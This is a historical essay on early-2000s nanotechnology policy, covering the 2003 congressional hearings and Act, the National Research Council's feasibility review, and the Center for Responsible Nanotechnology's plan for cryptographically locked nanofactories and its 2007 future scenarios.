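Christine Peterson had meanwhile taken the question to Congress. On 9 April 2003 she testified to the House Committee on Science on the social effects of nanotechnology, alongside Colvin, Ray Kurzweil and the political scientist Langdon Winner. According to the transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), her one suggestion for the nanotechnology bill was a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would put their technical cases to "a group of unbiased physicists". She argued that without this review, nobody could justify either a development project or a serious study of the consequences.

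This was a modest request, since a review would cost little compared with an $849 million program and either answer would have been useful. Her choice of judges was less sensible. Smalley's objections were about chemistry, and a panel without chemists would have persuaded few chemists.

In her written testimony, Peterson also argued for moving quickly. She argued that a project to build molecular manufacturing in 2003 would have to be large, so other countries could see and monitor it. As ordinary laboratory tools improved, smaller and better-hidden groups would be able to do the same work. The safest course might therefore be a fast, well-funded project that all interested parties could watch closely, and which might succeed in 10 to 15 years. However, such a project would itself improve the tools available to everyone. Peterson also told the committee that it would be "militarily disastrous"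 if neither the United States nor another democracy got there first, a claim that does not support letting every interested party watch.

Colvin wanted safety research money spent on existing problems. She said most academic researchers saw substantial problems with the self-replicating machines other witnesses had discussed, and that a health scandal over nanoparticles could taint the whole field, as had happened in biotechnology. Peterson agreed that nanoparticle research needed more money. She added that fears about the distant technology were spreading to the near-term one, so a feasibility study would help both.

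Kurzweil, like Drexler, worried more about deliberate abuse than about accidents, and he urged far greater spending on defensive technologies. He pointed to computer viruses, which defenders had contained by staying ahead of the attackers. Winner objected that computer viruses stay inside computers, whereas nanotechnology's products could enter people's bodies and the biosphere. Kurzweil also told the committee that self-replication was "really necessary" for making anything large. Drexler had described a factory without free-living replicators eleven years earlier, so Kurzweil, an ally of Foresight, was giving Congress a more alarming picture than the engineering required.

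Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was more interested in machine intelligence, which he considered the most explosive thing in the universe. He asked each witness how long it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil answered 26 years, Colvin 45, and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner hoped it would never happen and asked why the public should pay for it. Peterson was surprised that a congressman had raised the subject.

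### What Congress kept and what it cut

The committee amended its bill three weeks later. David Wu of Oregon added a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, as Peterson had asked. Sherman added a study of the rules that safe nanotechnology might need. He also extended the program's research on social concerns to the possible development of non-human intelligence. The committee rejected a proposal by Sherman and Chris Bell to reserve five per cent of the money for research on social and ethical questions, and another to require panels of ordinary citizens.

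According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Peterson and Kurzweil advised on the wording of the amendments, and the drafters used the Foresight Guidelines for the safety study. Freitas and Merkle, who wrote the book, had helped write the Guidelines and so had an interest in claiming this influence, but Sherman's list supports the claim. It includes the release of self-replicating machines into nature, the distribution of molecular manufacturing, and encryption. The encryption item probably came from Foresight's rules on encrypting blueprints, since its presence in a nanotechnology bill is otherwise hard to explain.

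The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19 (NIH, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*). The debate centred on possible effects on society, according to AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), but members were not necessarily worried about assemblers. Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, said that some concerns seemed to belong to "the realm of science fiction" while the effects of tiny particles on health were very real (Congressional Record, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, 2003).

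House and Senate negotiators then spent two months on a compromise that authorized nearly $3.7 billion (Semiconductor Digest, *U.S. House sends nanotechnology bill to Bush for expected signature*, 2003). President Bush signed the bill on 3 December, two days after Chemical & Engineering News published the end of the Drexler–Smalley debate.

Freitas and Merkle wrote that the final law called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly". This is wrong. Section 5 of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) has four parts. Subsection (a) orders a review of the whole program by the National Research Council every three years, covering thirteen subjects from technical achievements to ethical concerns. Subsection (b) orders the self-assembly study. Subsection (c) orders a second one-time study, on "the responsible development of nanotechnology", and subsection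 (d) sets a deadline of 10 June 2005 for the first review, which was to include both studies. A comparison with the House bill shows what happened to Foresight's topics:

| House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|
| Feasibility of molecular manufacturing | Replaced by feasibility of molecular self-assembly |
| Likely timing and a research agenda, if feasible | Cut |
| Self-replicating nanoscale machines | Kept |
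| Release of such machines into nature | Kept |
| Distribution of molecular manufacturing development | Cut |
| Encryption | Kept |
| Defensive technologies | Kept |
| Nanotechnology as "human brain extenders" | Kept, as "enhancement of human intelligence" |
| Nanotechnology in developing AI | Kept |

Congress kept six of Sherman's seven topics, and the words "including, but not limited to" left the Council free to add the seventh. Congress also set an earlier deadline for the safety study, for which the House bill had allowed six years. Elsewhere in the Act, it told the program to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Citizens' panels reappeared as one possible way to consult the public.

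Subsection (b) called for a study of molecular self-assembly instead of molecular manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules fall into a pattern by themselves, as water does when it freezes, whereas in molecular manufacturing a machine puts each piece in place. Scientists had been demonstrating self-assembly for years, and Glenn Reynolds compared the new study to one on whether integrated circuits were feasible. He hoped that officials would read the wording broadly. The phrase "molecular manufacturing" appears nowhere in the Act. Congress had ordered advice on self-replicating machines but deleted the study of whether molecular manufacturing, the technology behind them, was feasible.

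### The National Research Council's answer

The Council's committee read the wording broadly. After a workshop in February 2005, it quickly answered the question in the statute. Self-assembly was certainly feasible for making materials, such as membranes, and simple devices, such as medical sensors, because manufacturers already used it for both. The committee then chose to consider whether people could build complex systems from many components with molecular precision, which was close to the question Peterson had wanted answered.

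Self-assembly alone cannot reliably build products with many parts, because it has no way of correcting errors. If each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misplaced, a product with a thousand parts comes out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten thousand parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by restricting how parts can move and discarding bad components before the next stage.

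The committee also considered the opposite approach, cutting ever smaller patterns into silicon. Researchers at the University of Illinois had used a microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and in 2004 scientists connected with an Australian quantum computing project used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to atomic-scale patterning. Chip factories were then making wires 90 nanometres wide. If that width halved every five years, the wires would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, though the committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before then.

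The committee was more cautious about Drexler's factories. To make large objects cheaply, they would need very low error rates, very high speeds and almost no wasted energy. The committee accepted that the arguments for this performance used established science. But nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps, and showing that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel and to current studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison left open whether the factories could be built.

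*A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's 2006 review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, concluded that the speed, accuracy and efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to the laboratory. It endorsed neither Smalley's argument that assemblers were impossible nor Drexler's confidence in their performance.

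This result was important to anyone concerned with the dangers, because a committee of the country's leading scientific advisory body had considered molecular manufacturing and declined to rule it out. The experiments it recommended could also have served as warning signs. If a laboratory had shown that it could build complicated three-dimensional structures molecule by molecule, that would have settled much of the argument about feasibility.

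### From replicators to nanoparticles

The same review contained the study on responsible development, which assessed none of Foresight's six topics. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* shows that the committee had received Congress's list intact. In its chapter on the subject, the Council explained that it had concentrated on current research into environment, health and safety, and it discussed toxicity, protection for workers, chemical regulation and public trust.

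The committee had good reason to take nanoparticles seriously. Two teams had put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats, and each had found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary carbon black. The results were hard to interpret because the nanotubes contained leftover metals and clumped into bundles. Published studies of soot and other incidental fine particles outnumbered those of engineered ones by about a hundred to one. The committee concluded that nobody could yet assess the risk rigorously, called for much more research, and advised some precautions in the meantime.

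The committee's reasons for taking up nanoparticles did not justify leaving out self-replicating machines. It had just found that the future of molecular manufacturing was unpredictable, not that it posed no risk. In a few pages, it could have said the same about self-replicating machines and named the developments that would make a fuller study worthwhile. Only a small circle of people would have missed those pages, though, while workers were already breathing in nanoparticles.

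Britain had taken a similar approach in 2004, when the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies*, a report for the British government. The report recommended a research program on the toxicity of nanomaterials. It also recommended studies of each product's effects from raw material to disposal, to check that making and disposing of the product did not cancel out the savings from using it. It discussed gray goo only in an annex. The government agreed that more research was necessary but at first announced no plans for it.

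Federal spending reflected this view of the risks. US agencies planned to spend $38.5 million on the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology and $42.6 million on ethical and legal questions and public communication, together about 8 per cent of planned federal spending on nanotechnology. The campaign group Environmental Defense wanted at least $100 million a year for the health and environmental research alone. Self-replication still received some attention. In 2003 the National Science Foundation gave $1.3 million to a group at the University of South Carolina. The group planned, among other things, to study self-replicating systems, from the growth of nanotubes to universal assemblers, and to examine which risks could be quantified. No agency was required to act on its findings.

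### The 2007 roadmap

Foresight next set out to describe how people might develop molecular manufacturing. It worked with Battelle, a large non-profit research organization that helps run several US national laboratories. In 2007 they published a technology roadmap for "productive nanosystems", meaning molecular-scale systems that make atomically precise products under programmed control. The partnership gave Foresight access to laboratory scientists, and the new term avoided the word "assembler".

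The accompanying working papers, published by the Foresight Institute (2007), show how far the search had widened. Some cover building diamond-like structures mechanically with a microscope tip, the approach closest to *Nanosystems*. Others deal with engineered proteins, DNA-guided self-assembly, and growing crystals in patterned atomic layers. One is titled "Limitations of Bottom-Up Assembly". The collection does not present a single plan because the organizers wanted to preserve the full range of participants' ideas.

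This was closer to what the National Research Council had asked for than anything in the argument with Smalley. Proteins and DNA already build precise structures in water, as Smalley had accepted, so researchers could start with them without first settling the dispute over dry chemistry. They would still have to progress from these to building machines that work with diamond or metal, which Smalley had doubted anybody could do.

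## The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and its plan for controlled factories, 2002 to 2006

While Foresight and its critics argued about whether anyone could build a nanofactory, CRN assumed that somebody would, probably soon, and worked on how the world should manage it. CRN grew out of an email exchange. Chris Phoenix, a former software engineer in Arizona, sent Mike Treder his research on how quickly molecular manufacturing might arrive. Treder, a New Yorker with a background in business and non-profit work, replied under the subject line "Holy hell!" According to Semiconductor Digest's *Voices from the grass roots call for responsible nano policy* (2003), the two had never met as of May 2003, five months after they founded CRN.

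CRN had no paid staff. It was an affiliate of World Care, an international charity, and its website said that it depended completely on small grants and individual gifts. Phoenix and Treder told the futurist Jamais Cascio that they had given CRN their time instead of pursuing paying careers. Cascio (2006) published the interview in *Revolution in a Box*. He belonged to a task force that CRN had set up, but he pressed the founders on the weak points of their plan.

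CRN and Foresight agreed on a good deal, including the need for a government study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Foresight ran conferences and prizes for researchers and issued Guidelines for developers on how to design safe machines. But CRN concentrated on what would happen after development, when somebody would have to decide who could own a factory and what it could make. It wanted the technology developed "as fast as it can be done safely and responsibly", because it thought less careful people would otherwise build it first.

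The founders also rejected the strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might pose a risk. They preferred an active form, which calls for choosing the least risky plan that is realistically available. Doing nothing counts as one of those plans and has its own risks. Two months before CRN's founding, Phoenix had argued in *Science, Nanotechnology, and Responsibility* (2002) that limiting research so early would only increase ignorance.

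CRN thought its work was urgent because it expected molecular manufacturing to arrive soon. In a 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix wrote that there was "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told Semiconductor Digest that claims of rapid development were "nonsense", and molecular manufacturing had indeed not arrived by 2013.

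### Eleven risks

In April 2003 CRN published a list of eleven risks. In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers* (2003), Phoenix called the findings preliminary and asked for criticism. The risks, as CRN's website described them, were:

- economic disruption from a flood of cheap products
- economic oppression through artificially high prices
- criminal and terrorist use
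- abusive restrictions on people's freedom
- social disruption from new products and ways of living
- an unstable arms race
- environmental damage from unregulated products
- free-roaming self-replicators, or gray goo
- a black market in the technology
- competing programs to develop it
- attempts to give it up altogether

CRN thought the last three would make the others worse. Reducing some of the risks can also increase others. A government that keeps prices high to protect jobs creates the second risk while reducing the first, and one that searches every home for illegal weapons creates the fourth while reducing the third. These conflicts are the most useful feature of the list because they rule out any policy that simply takes one control to its limit. CRN had already warned in *Patchwork regulation of nanotech could be grave danger, warns CRN* (2003) that separate national regulations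 might do more harm than the problems they were meant to solve.

The founders feared war most. They told Cascio that a medium-sized country with sole possession of the technology would be a superpower, and that a sufficiently ruthless one might become the only superpower. *Risks and Benefits of Molecular Manufacturing*, part of a press kit from the news website Nanotechnology Now, explains why a nanotechnology arms race would be less stable than the nuclear one. The new weapons would be easier to develop and build in secret, and easier to use and control. Stockpiles would be nearly worthless because each generation of weapons would soon be obsolete. A country that was briefly ahead would therefore have a reason to strike before it lost its lead.

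Phoenix expected such a strike to end either in one power dominating the world and denying everyone else the technology, or in a series of increasingly destructive wars. He thought that once the weapons had spread, keeping them from guerrillas would mean inspecting "literally every cubic millimeter" or watching entire populations continuously. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, a column for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Treder argued that countries that can make everything at home lose customers and suppliers abroad, and with them a reason to keep the peace. He noted that China relied on more than $40 billion of foreign investment a year. Trade is a weak guarantee of peace, as the European powers showed in 1914, but a sudden collapse of exports could cause unrest.

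The founders also feared what governments might do to their own citizens. In IEET's *A Time to Prepare*, Treder claimed that a nanofactory could make networked computers for everyone in the world for less than a million dollars, and that another million would cover networked cameras to watch them. Phoenix estimated that two pounds of raw material would cost a dollar or less. At that price, a million dollars buys about a seventh of a gram per person, which is enough only if computers shrink as far as Drexler expected.

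CRN ranked gray goo much lower. It thought gray goo had almost no military or commercial value, but did not rule out its use by blackmailers or reckless hobbyists. It compared the hobbyists to people who release computer viruses written by others (*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

### Separate rules for the factory and its products

Phoenix and Treder (2003) made CRN's main proposal in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, a response to an early version of Glenn Reynolds's study of regulation. Reynolds had placed policies on a single line from a complete ban to no restriction, where each step toward safety gives up some of the benefits. Phoenix and Treder thought that regulating the factory and its products separately could avoid much of this loss.

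They reasoned that a car built by a nanofactory can no more turn into gray goo than a steel car can. Most products cannot make anything, so existing kinds of safety agency could judge them one by one. But a nanofactory can make weapons or a second, unrestricted factory. They therefore wanted every factory to make only designs that a central authority had approved. A factory with that restriction could itself be an approved product, and people could copy it without limit.

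Wide distribution was part of CRN's safety plan. If the authority kept factories scarce, people who wanted cheap goods would turn to a black market or support a second development project, which would be easier than the first because everyone would know it could succeed. Drexler had proposed limited assemblers in 1986 for much the same reason. He would have limited what each assembler could do, whereas CRN's factories could build almost anything and depended on a lock for safety.

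This would probably weaken the motive for rival projects among people who wanted houses, tools or computers. It would do little to weaken the motive of an army that wanted weapons, since the library would not supply them. Giving out millions of factories would also give every would-be attacker a machine to take apart.

### From a design to a finished bicycle

Suppose an amateur in Nairobi designs an electric bicycle and a customer in Lima wants one.

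The designer's software provides ready-made blocks, each about 1,000 atoms on a side and containing about a billion atoms. If the blocks are diamond, each is roughly 180 nanometres across, several times smaller than a bacterium, and a ten-kilogram bicycle contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ of them. Nobody could place so many by hand, so the designer combines larger parts from earlier designs. A block may hold a tiny motor or computer, but never the machinery for positioning reactive molecules. Phoenix and Treder thought designers could therefore be as inventive as they liked without being able to create a new kind of nanofactory.

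The software would then check the strength of the design, the energy and power it contains, and its computing power. Many simple products would need no other review. An electric bicycle might also go to human inspectors, as a new vehicle does now. Until they approved it, only the designer could have it made.

After approval, the library adds the designer's licence fee and any local restrictions to the file, then signs it digitally. The signature is a code that the library computes from the file with a secret key. Each factory holds a matching public key that can check the signature but cannot produce one. If anyone changes a single digit of the design, the check fails.

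The customer's factory, which is about the size of a microwave oven, contacts the library and verifies the library's identity cryptographically. The library checks that the customer has paid and that Lima allows the bicycle, then sends the signed file. The factory verifies the signature and starts work. Its fabricators make the blocks, and larger machinery joins them into parts. Because the bicycle is larger than the factory, it would have to come out folded or in pieces.

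The same procedure would apply if the customer asked for a second factory for a neighbour. A medical instrument might also need a doctor's request. If the customer fed in a weapon design from another source, the design would have no valid signature, so the factory would do nothing.

### The claim that the lock could be "virtually unbreakable"

Phoenix and Treder believed that existing technology could enforce all this, and that the control structure could be "virtually unbreakable". They pointed to the cryptography in smart cards and mobile phones, which they expected would soon protect films and music too.

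Forging a good digital signature is extremely hard, so an attacker would find it easier to steal the library's secret key, bribe an official who approves designs, or alter the part of the factory that checks signatures. Copy protection already had a discouraging record by 2003. Pirates had cloned the smart cards for pay television in the 1990s, and programmers had broken the encryption on DVDs in 1999. Those failures cost companies some income, but Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that a failure in a nanofactory could produce another nanofactory with no lock at all.

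CRN assumed that a factory could copy itself in an hour. If somebody unlocked one factory, and it and all its copies kept copying themselves, there would be 2²⁴ factories, or 16,777,216, after 24 hours, which would leave little time to respond. This calculation does not appear in CRN's paper, and it ignores the supply of raw material and power.

Both would slow the process. *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (Phoenix, 2002) gave two pounds as a plausible weight for a tabletop factory, and 17 million of them would weigh about 15,000 tonnes. If construction takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, the figure Freitas took from Drexler, each factory would draw about 25 kilowatts while copying itself, so an ordinary house could run only one or two. But the thief does not need 17 million. Ten doublings make 1,024 factories, which together weigh less than a tonne, and accomplices in different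 houses could each run one. Phoenix and Treder similarly told Cascio that one factory could lead to thousands more in a day or less.

Their paper offered several defences against tampering. A factory could report any attempt to open it, so that police could arrest the person at once. It could also require a constant connection to the library and permanently disable itself if the connection failed. If engineers discovered a flaw in one model, the library could shut down every factory of that type.

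These measures would make the first break harder but would not affect unlocked copies, which would neither report to the library nor follow its instructions. Phoenix and Treder wanted nanofactories to supply emergency aid, but because the factories would need a permanent connection, a long network failure in an earthquake or a war would disable them when people needed that aid.

With so many factories in use, each would have to be extremely secure. If there are a billion, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being unlocked in a given year, the chance that at least one is unlocked that year is about 63 per cent. Foresight's 99.99 per cent argument against bans therefore also applies to CRN's lock. The lock would stop most people and might delay skilled attackers for years, but the world would still need defences against whoever got through.

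Cascio raised this problem in the interview, saying that copy protection stops ordinary people from making a backup but does little to stop professional pirates. The founders replied that it was too early to dismiss all regulation from above, but they were less confident in central control than in 2003. They now thought unrestricted manufacturing would be easy to outlaw but far harder to prevent, and that banning private ownership of factories worldwide was "likely impossible, and certainly oppressive".

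They also defended open-source design, in which anyone may use and improve a published design, because it could produce new defences as well as new weapons. They suspected that a thousand people with access to the technology might be nearly as dangerous as a million, in which case much of a lock's safety would disappear long before everyone had broken it.

### Who would run the library

Whoever held the library's secret key could decide what everyone else could make, and could sign a weapon design for their own use. In 2003, Phoenix and Treder left this "central authority" mostly undefined and promised further papers on its administration. They said that national security would demand limits on weapons, and that regulation would have to protect the interests of existing military and commercial institutions. Governments would presumably keep factories that could make weapons for their armed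 forces, so the lock would control citizens but not the governments whose arms race CRN feared most.

Phoenix had considered the problem of administration a month before the paper appeared. He started from the writer Jane Jacobs, who had distinguished the ethics of guarding from the ethics of trading. Foresight Institute's *Can we have some regulation of nanotech* includes an earlier note in which he found her work, as others had extended it, very helpful for thinking about regulation. He described three systems:

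| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Rely on it | Shun it | Shun it |
| Trade | Shun it | Rely on it | Shun it |
| Truth | Deceive when the task requires it | Be honest | Publish everything |
| Property | Defend territory | Respect contracts | Respect authorship, ignore ownership |

Guardian ethics suit armies and police. Phoenix thought an outbreak of gray goo might require a force with broad powers over people and property, and that this force would have to be incorruptible, which is why guardians should not trade. Commercial ethics suit companies, which would develop most products but have no obligation to anyone who cannot pay. Information ethics suit things that people can copy for almost nothing, such as the free Linux operating system. A nanofactory would make many physical goods nearly as cheap to copy as software, so volunteers could design a water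 pump and give copies to everyone who needed one.

Phoenix concluded that no organization could follow all three systems at once, because a practice that suits one can cause failure in another. Publishing everything would undermine a military defense, for example, and deceiving customers would ruin a business. He thought that even separate branches under one management would be difficult, so he wanted several organizations with clear boundaries.

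This is a good objection to CRN's own library. The library would have to keep weapon designs from criminals, collect fees for companies, and give free designs to the poor, which are tasks for a guardian, a merchant and a volunteer respectively. The plan could still work if the library only stored and signed files while separate bodies made the decisions, but the security of the whole system would still depend on the people who held the signing key. The Foresight Institute's earlier *Administering Nanotechnology* listed what an administering body would need, including the trust of people with widely different ideologies and the ability to act both quickly and prudently, and few existing institutions come close to meeting these requirements.

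In 2003 Treder called for a single worldwide development program, and in *Global Geoethical Implementation of Nanofactory Production* (Treder, 2006) he thought a treaty organization would probably be necessary. The agreements would have to be in place before the technology was, and he feared that negotiating them would take longer than building the first factory. A single program would do more to limit the arms race than any lock on a factory. But it would require the major military powers to share the technology that each had most reason to want for itself, and CRN had no means of persuading them.

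### Thirty studies and a talk to the National Academy

Phoenix and Treder did not claim to know enough to settle these questions. CRN proposed thirty "essential studies" and published some preliminary conclusions. The abstract in *Nanotechnology*, an entry in MERLOT's catalogue of teaching materials, lists five groups of studies: basic theory, what the technology might be able to do, how to build the first system, what its products could do, and policy.

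CRN wanted researchers to work on all of these studies at once, because it expected a crisis and thought there might be no time to make policy after the technical answers came in. This could waste money that a cautious sponsor would save by funding the studies in order and stopping if the theory failed, but studies are cheap compared with the dangers CRN described. In IEET's *Does 10% = Halfway?*, Treder agreed that nanoparticles needed more safety research, but considered molecular manufacturing far more serious. He thought the thirty studies might take the world halfway to where it needed to be. The Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology and Risk* (2004) reports that in November 2004 CRN also opened Wise-Nano, a website where volunteers could research such questions together.

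CRN's best chance to influence official opinion came in February 2005, when the National Academy committee reviewing the federal nanotechnology program asked it for a presentation. Phoenix (2005) published a revised version of the presentation as *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, which divided the technology into three milestones. Basic molecular manufacturing means assembling molecules precisely under digital control. Exponential manufacturing means using such systems to build more of them, and integrated manufacturing means combining their output into large products.

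He thought researchers had nearly reached the first milestone. Liao and Seeman had built a DNA machine that could be programmed to assemble different DNA strands, and Oyabu had removed and replaced single silicon atoms with the tip of a microscope, using only mechanical force. Both were examples of controlled assembly, but neither machine could copy itself.

Phoenix explained the importance of the second milestone with a calculation about size. The time a tool needs to make its own mass is its mass divided by the mass it deposits per second. If the tool becomes ten times smaller in every direction, its mass falls by a factor of 1,000, and it can move about ten times as fast. It therefore makes its own mass about 10,000 times sooner. In general,

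*t* ∝ *L*⁴,

where *t* is that time and *L* is the length of the tool.

A scanning probe microscope that weighs two kilograms, measures ten centimetres and places ten carbon atoms a second would need about 10²⁵ seconds, or 300 million billion years, to produce its own weight. A tool a million times smaller would need about ten seconds. Phoenix's published times are ten times longer, apparently because he left out the ten operations per second, but the error does not affect his argument. He considered even a tool that took 10,000 seconds worthwhile, about the time an inkjet printer takes to print its own weight in ink.

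For the third milestone, he argued that a large product could tolerate faulty parts if it carried spares. If eight devices share one spare, and each of the nine has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the group fails only when two or more devices do, which happens about 0.34 per cent of the time. Eight such groups with a spare group fail about 0.04 per cent of the time, and further levels reduce the rate again. This works if failures are independent, but a design error that affects every device would defeat it.

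The scaling argument also weakens CRN's rule about billion-atom blocks. Blocks 180 nanometres wide are too big to position single molecules by themselves, but a much larger microscope can do it because only its tip has to be small. By Phoenix's scaling, a manipulator ten micrometres long could perform 100,000 operations a second. It could place the 100 million atoms of a 100-nanometre tool in about 17 minutes, if it had a suitable tip and was programmed with the right reactions. CRN did want strict control over any product that could manipulate molecules. The design system's safety would then depend on reviewers or their software recognizing such a product among millions of harmless robots and toys.

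When the committee reported in 2006, the second and third milestones, on which all of CRN's policy work depended, were still only calculations.

### The Task Force and its essays

In August 2005 CRN formed a Global Task Force of more than 60 volunteers to study the policy questions. Treder presented it as the counterpart of the technical roadmap that Foresight was preparing with Battelle. He expected the roadmap to speed up development and so make the policy work more urgent. The Task Force planned to use the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and revise their answers after seeing what the others said. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, agreed to help.

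The members began with essays on what worried them most. The journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* published eleven in March 2006 and eleven more that May. CRN announced the first set in *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006). Treder wrote about weapons, Tom Cowper about policing, and Freitas and Steve Burgess about the economics of nearly free goods. Treder explained that CRN wanted to define the challenges before recommending solutions, although it had published its own, the controlled factory, three years earlier.

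In *Corporate Cornucopia*, Vassar (2006) called molecular manufacturing the largest commercial opportunity of all time, but questioned whether a company could profit from it, because he thought its military importance and ease of copying would make the value hard to capture. That is a problem for any plan that relies on companies to develop the first factory and then let everyone copy it.

J. Storrs Hall's "Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?" dealt most directly with AI. A takeoff is a period in which AI begins to improve very rapidly, perhaps by designing its own successors. David Brin's "Singularities and Nightmares" covered the broader prospect of intelligence growing beyond what people can foresee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the ethics of technological revolutions for the second set, according to the Foresight Institute's *Eleven new nanotech essays from CRN*. Both he and Michael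 Vassar were later prominent in organizations working on AI risk. CRN's founders, Treder and Phoenix, came to list "radically enhanced intelligences" as a danger alongside global war and oppressive government in *Small Machines, Big Choices*.

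## The 2007 scenarios and the end of the Center

CRN's Task Force spent 2006 describing its members' concerns. In January 2007, the Center began turning those concerns into scenarios. A dozen experts from four countries took part in a workshop run by Jamais Cascio, according to IEET's *Treder's CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios* (2007). Their task was to imagine worlds of about 2020 in which molecular manufacturing already existed.

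CRN then gathered more than 50 people from six continents. Its press release calls them collaborators, but the introduction to the finished work, *Nano Tomorrows*, calls them "potential collaborators" and names thirty, including Phoenix and Treder. Over several months they held "virtual workshops" by conference call, internet chat and shared online documents. CRN gave them one instruction, which was that nanofactories should arrive in the scenarios by 2022. In December 2007 it published eight scenarios on its website and on Nanowerk, a nanotechnology news site.

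### How the scenarios were meant to work

A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, while a scenario writer describes how one event could plausibly lead to another and need not think the whole chain likely. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable. If a story depends on ten independent events, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. CRN's stories depend on far more than ten events, so they should not be faulted because history went differently.

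Planners test decisions by writing several possible futures and looking for a policy that works tolerably in all of them, which they call robust. A farmer who cannot tell whether the summer will be wet or dry might plant a crop that does fairly well either way, even though another crop would do better in a wet year. CRN warned that a response that looked robust in one scenario could be dangerous in another. It left readers to compare the scenarios themselves.

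The test is limited by the range of futures it covers. CRN called molecular manufacturing a textbook "critical uncertainty", a development that would change almost everything but whose course nobody knows. Yet CRN treated only how it would arrive as uncertain and fixed the latest date in advance.

Treder defended the date in the press release, ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*, calling 15 years "arguably optimistic" but "by no means outrageous". CRN cited four recent events in support:

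- the National Research Council's call for experiments
- a request from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for proposals on building with microscope tips at close to atomic precision
- British grants for machines that would build materials molecule by molecule
- the roadmap from Foresight and Battelle

None of these signs of interest supports a particular date. The Council had written that nobody could reliably predict how well such factories would perform. The chemist Damian Allis, who had taken part in the roadmap, was also cautious in *Productive Nanosystems* (Allis, 2007), an essay for CRN's October newsletter. He stressed that the roadmap was not a roadmap to molecular manufacturing, although he thought the difference was largely one of wording. He expected scientists to control matter atom by atom within 50 years, but described the mature productive nanosystem as a distant idea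 far beyond current understanding.

### "Secret Military Development"

The first scenario, published as Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007), begins in 2011, when insurgents use cheap 3D printers to make several hundred small drones, load them with explosives and fly them at an American base near Kandahar. Three years later, terrorists use the same design to spread a virulent influenza in four American cities, and a few thousand people die. Congress passes a law that forces printer manufacturers to install monitoring software and puts biological laboratories under central control. The President also orders a secret program to develop molecular manufacturing.

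The program succeeds in February 2017 and gives the US military the first nanofactory. China started two years before the Americans but does not succeed until early 2020.

The Americans waste their three-year lead. The President bans any use that could reveal the technology unless the strategic gain passes a set threshold. In its one large project, the government scatters millions of tiny surveillance devices across the country, many disguised as the radio tags on consumer goods. In August 2020 China announces its own success by disarming North Korea in six minutes, and is widely applauded. The following January, hobbyists in Texas notice the tags on their cereal boxes behaving oddly, and the American program comes to light. The country is short of oil by then, and people ask why the government kept the technology to itself when it could have made solar material for pennies.

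A declared program with civilian uses would have served the United States better than a secret one. Secrecy kept nothing from China, because China was already running its own program, which the CIA never discovered. Declaring the American program would have given the two governments something to negotiate about, though it might also have made China hurry.

The printer law resembles CRN's own plan for locked nanofactories. In the story it works fairly well, because printers without the monitoring software soon fall behind the newest models. An unlocked nanofactory would not go out of date so easily, since its owner could use it to build a better one.

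### "Positive Expectations"

CRN's *Positive Expectations* starts from the same printers but ends happily. In 2008 hobbyists take up RepRap, a real project to design a printer that makes many of its own parts. Three years later an international group publishes a common standard so that components and materials from different makers work together. A solar company then publishes a modification for printing solar cells. The printed cells are very inefficient but cheap enough to sell. By 2018 Chinese road crews are making most of the components for solar-collecting roads on site.

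In this scenario, the first nanofactory has no specified builder or date. By the time the technology matures, people have been manufacturing things at home for years, and engineers design the first atomically precise devices to fit the existing standard. Unrestricted machines remain scarce because of public safety concerns. Home nanofactories instead use certified, ready-made "nanoblocks", which satisfy most customers. This is close to what Phoenix and Treder proposed in 2003.

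The troubles in the story are familiar. American regulators cannot decide whether a microscopic robot that treats Alzheimer's disease is a drug, so patients go to Singapore, Thailand and India for it, and later to cruise ships in international waters. Residents of a Los Angeles neighbourhood put public cameras on their home-made network, which helps overturn a wrongful conviction but also starts a long legal fight about privacy. The story already includes the policies that help: certification of the dangerous parts and early adoption of open standards.

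The weak point of CRN's most hopeful scenario is the absence of an arms race. The scenario mostly leaves out war, which CRN feared more than anything else. Cheap printers meet much of the demand for consumer goods, so companies have less reason to rush toward nanofactories. But armies want weapons, and the scenario doesn't explain why printers would satisfy them.

### "Negative Drivers"

In CRN's *Negative Drivers*, a disease called the Rot breaks out in China in 2009. Governments restrict travel but keep importing Chinese goods. The virus survives on synthetic fibres, and shipments of clothing carry it into American neighbourhoods. About a tenth of the population dies in each country, world trade breaks down and the dollar collapses.

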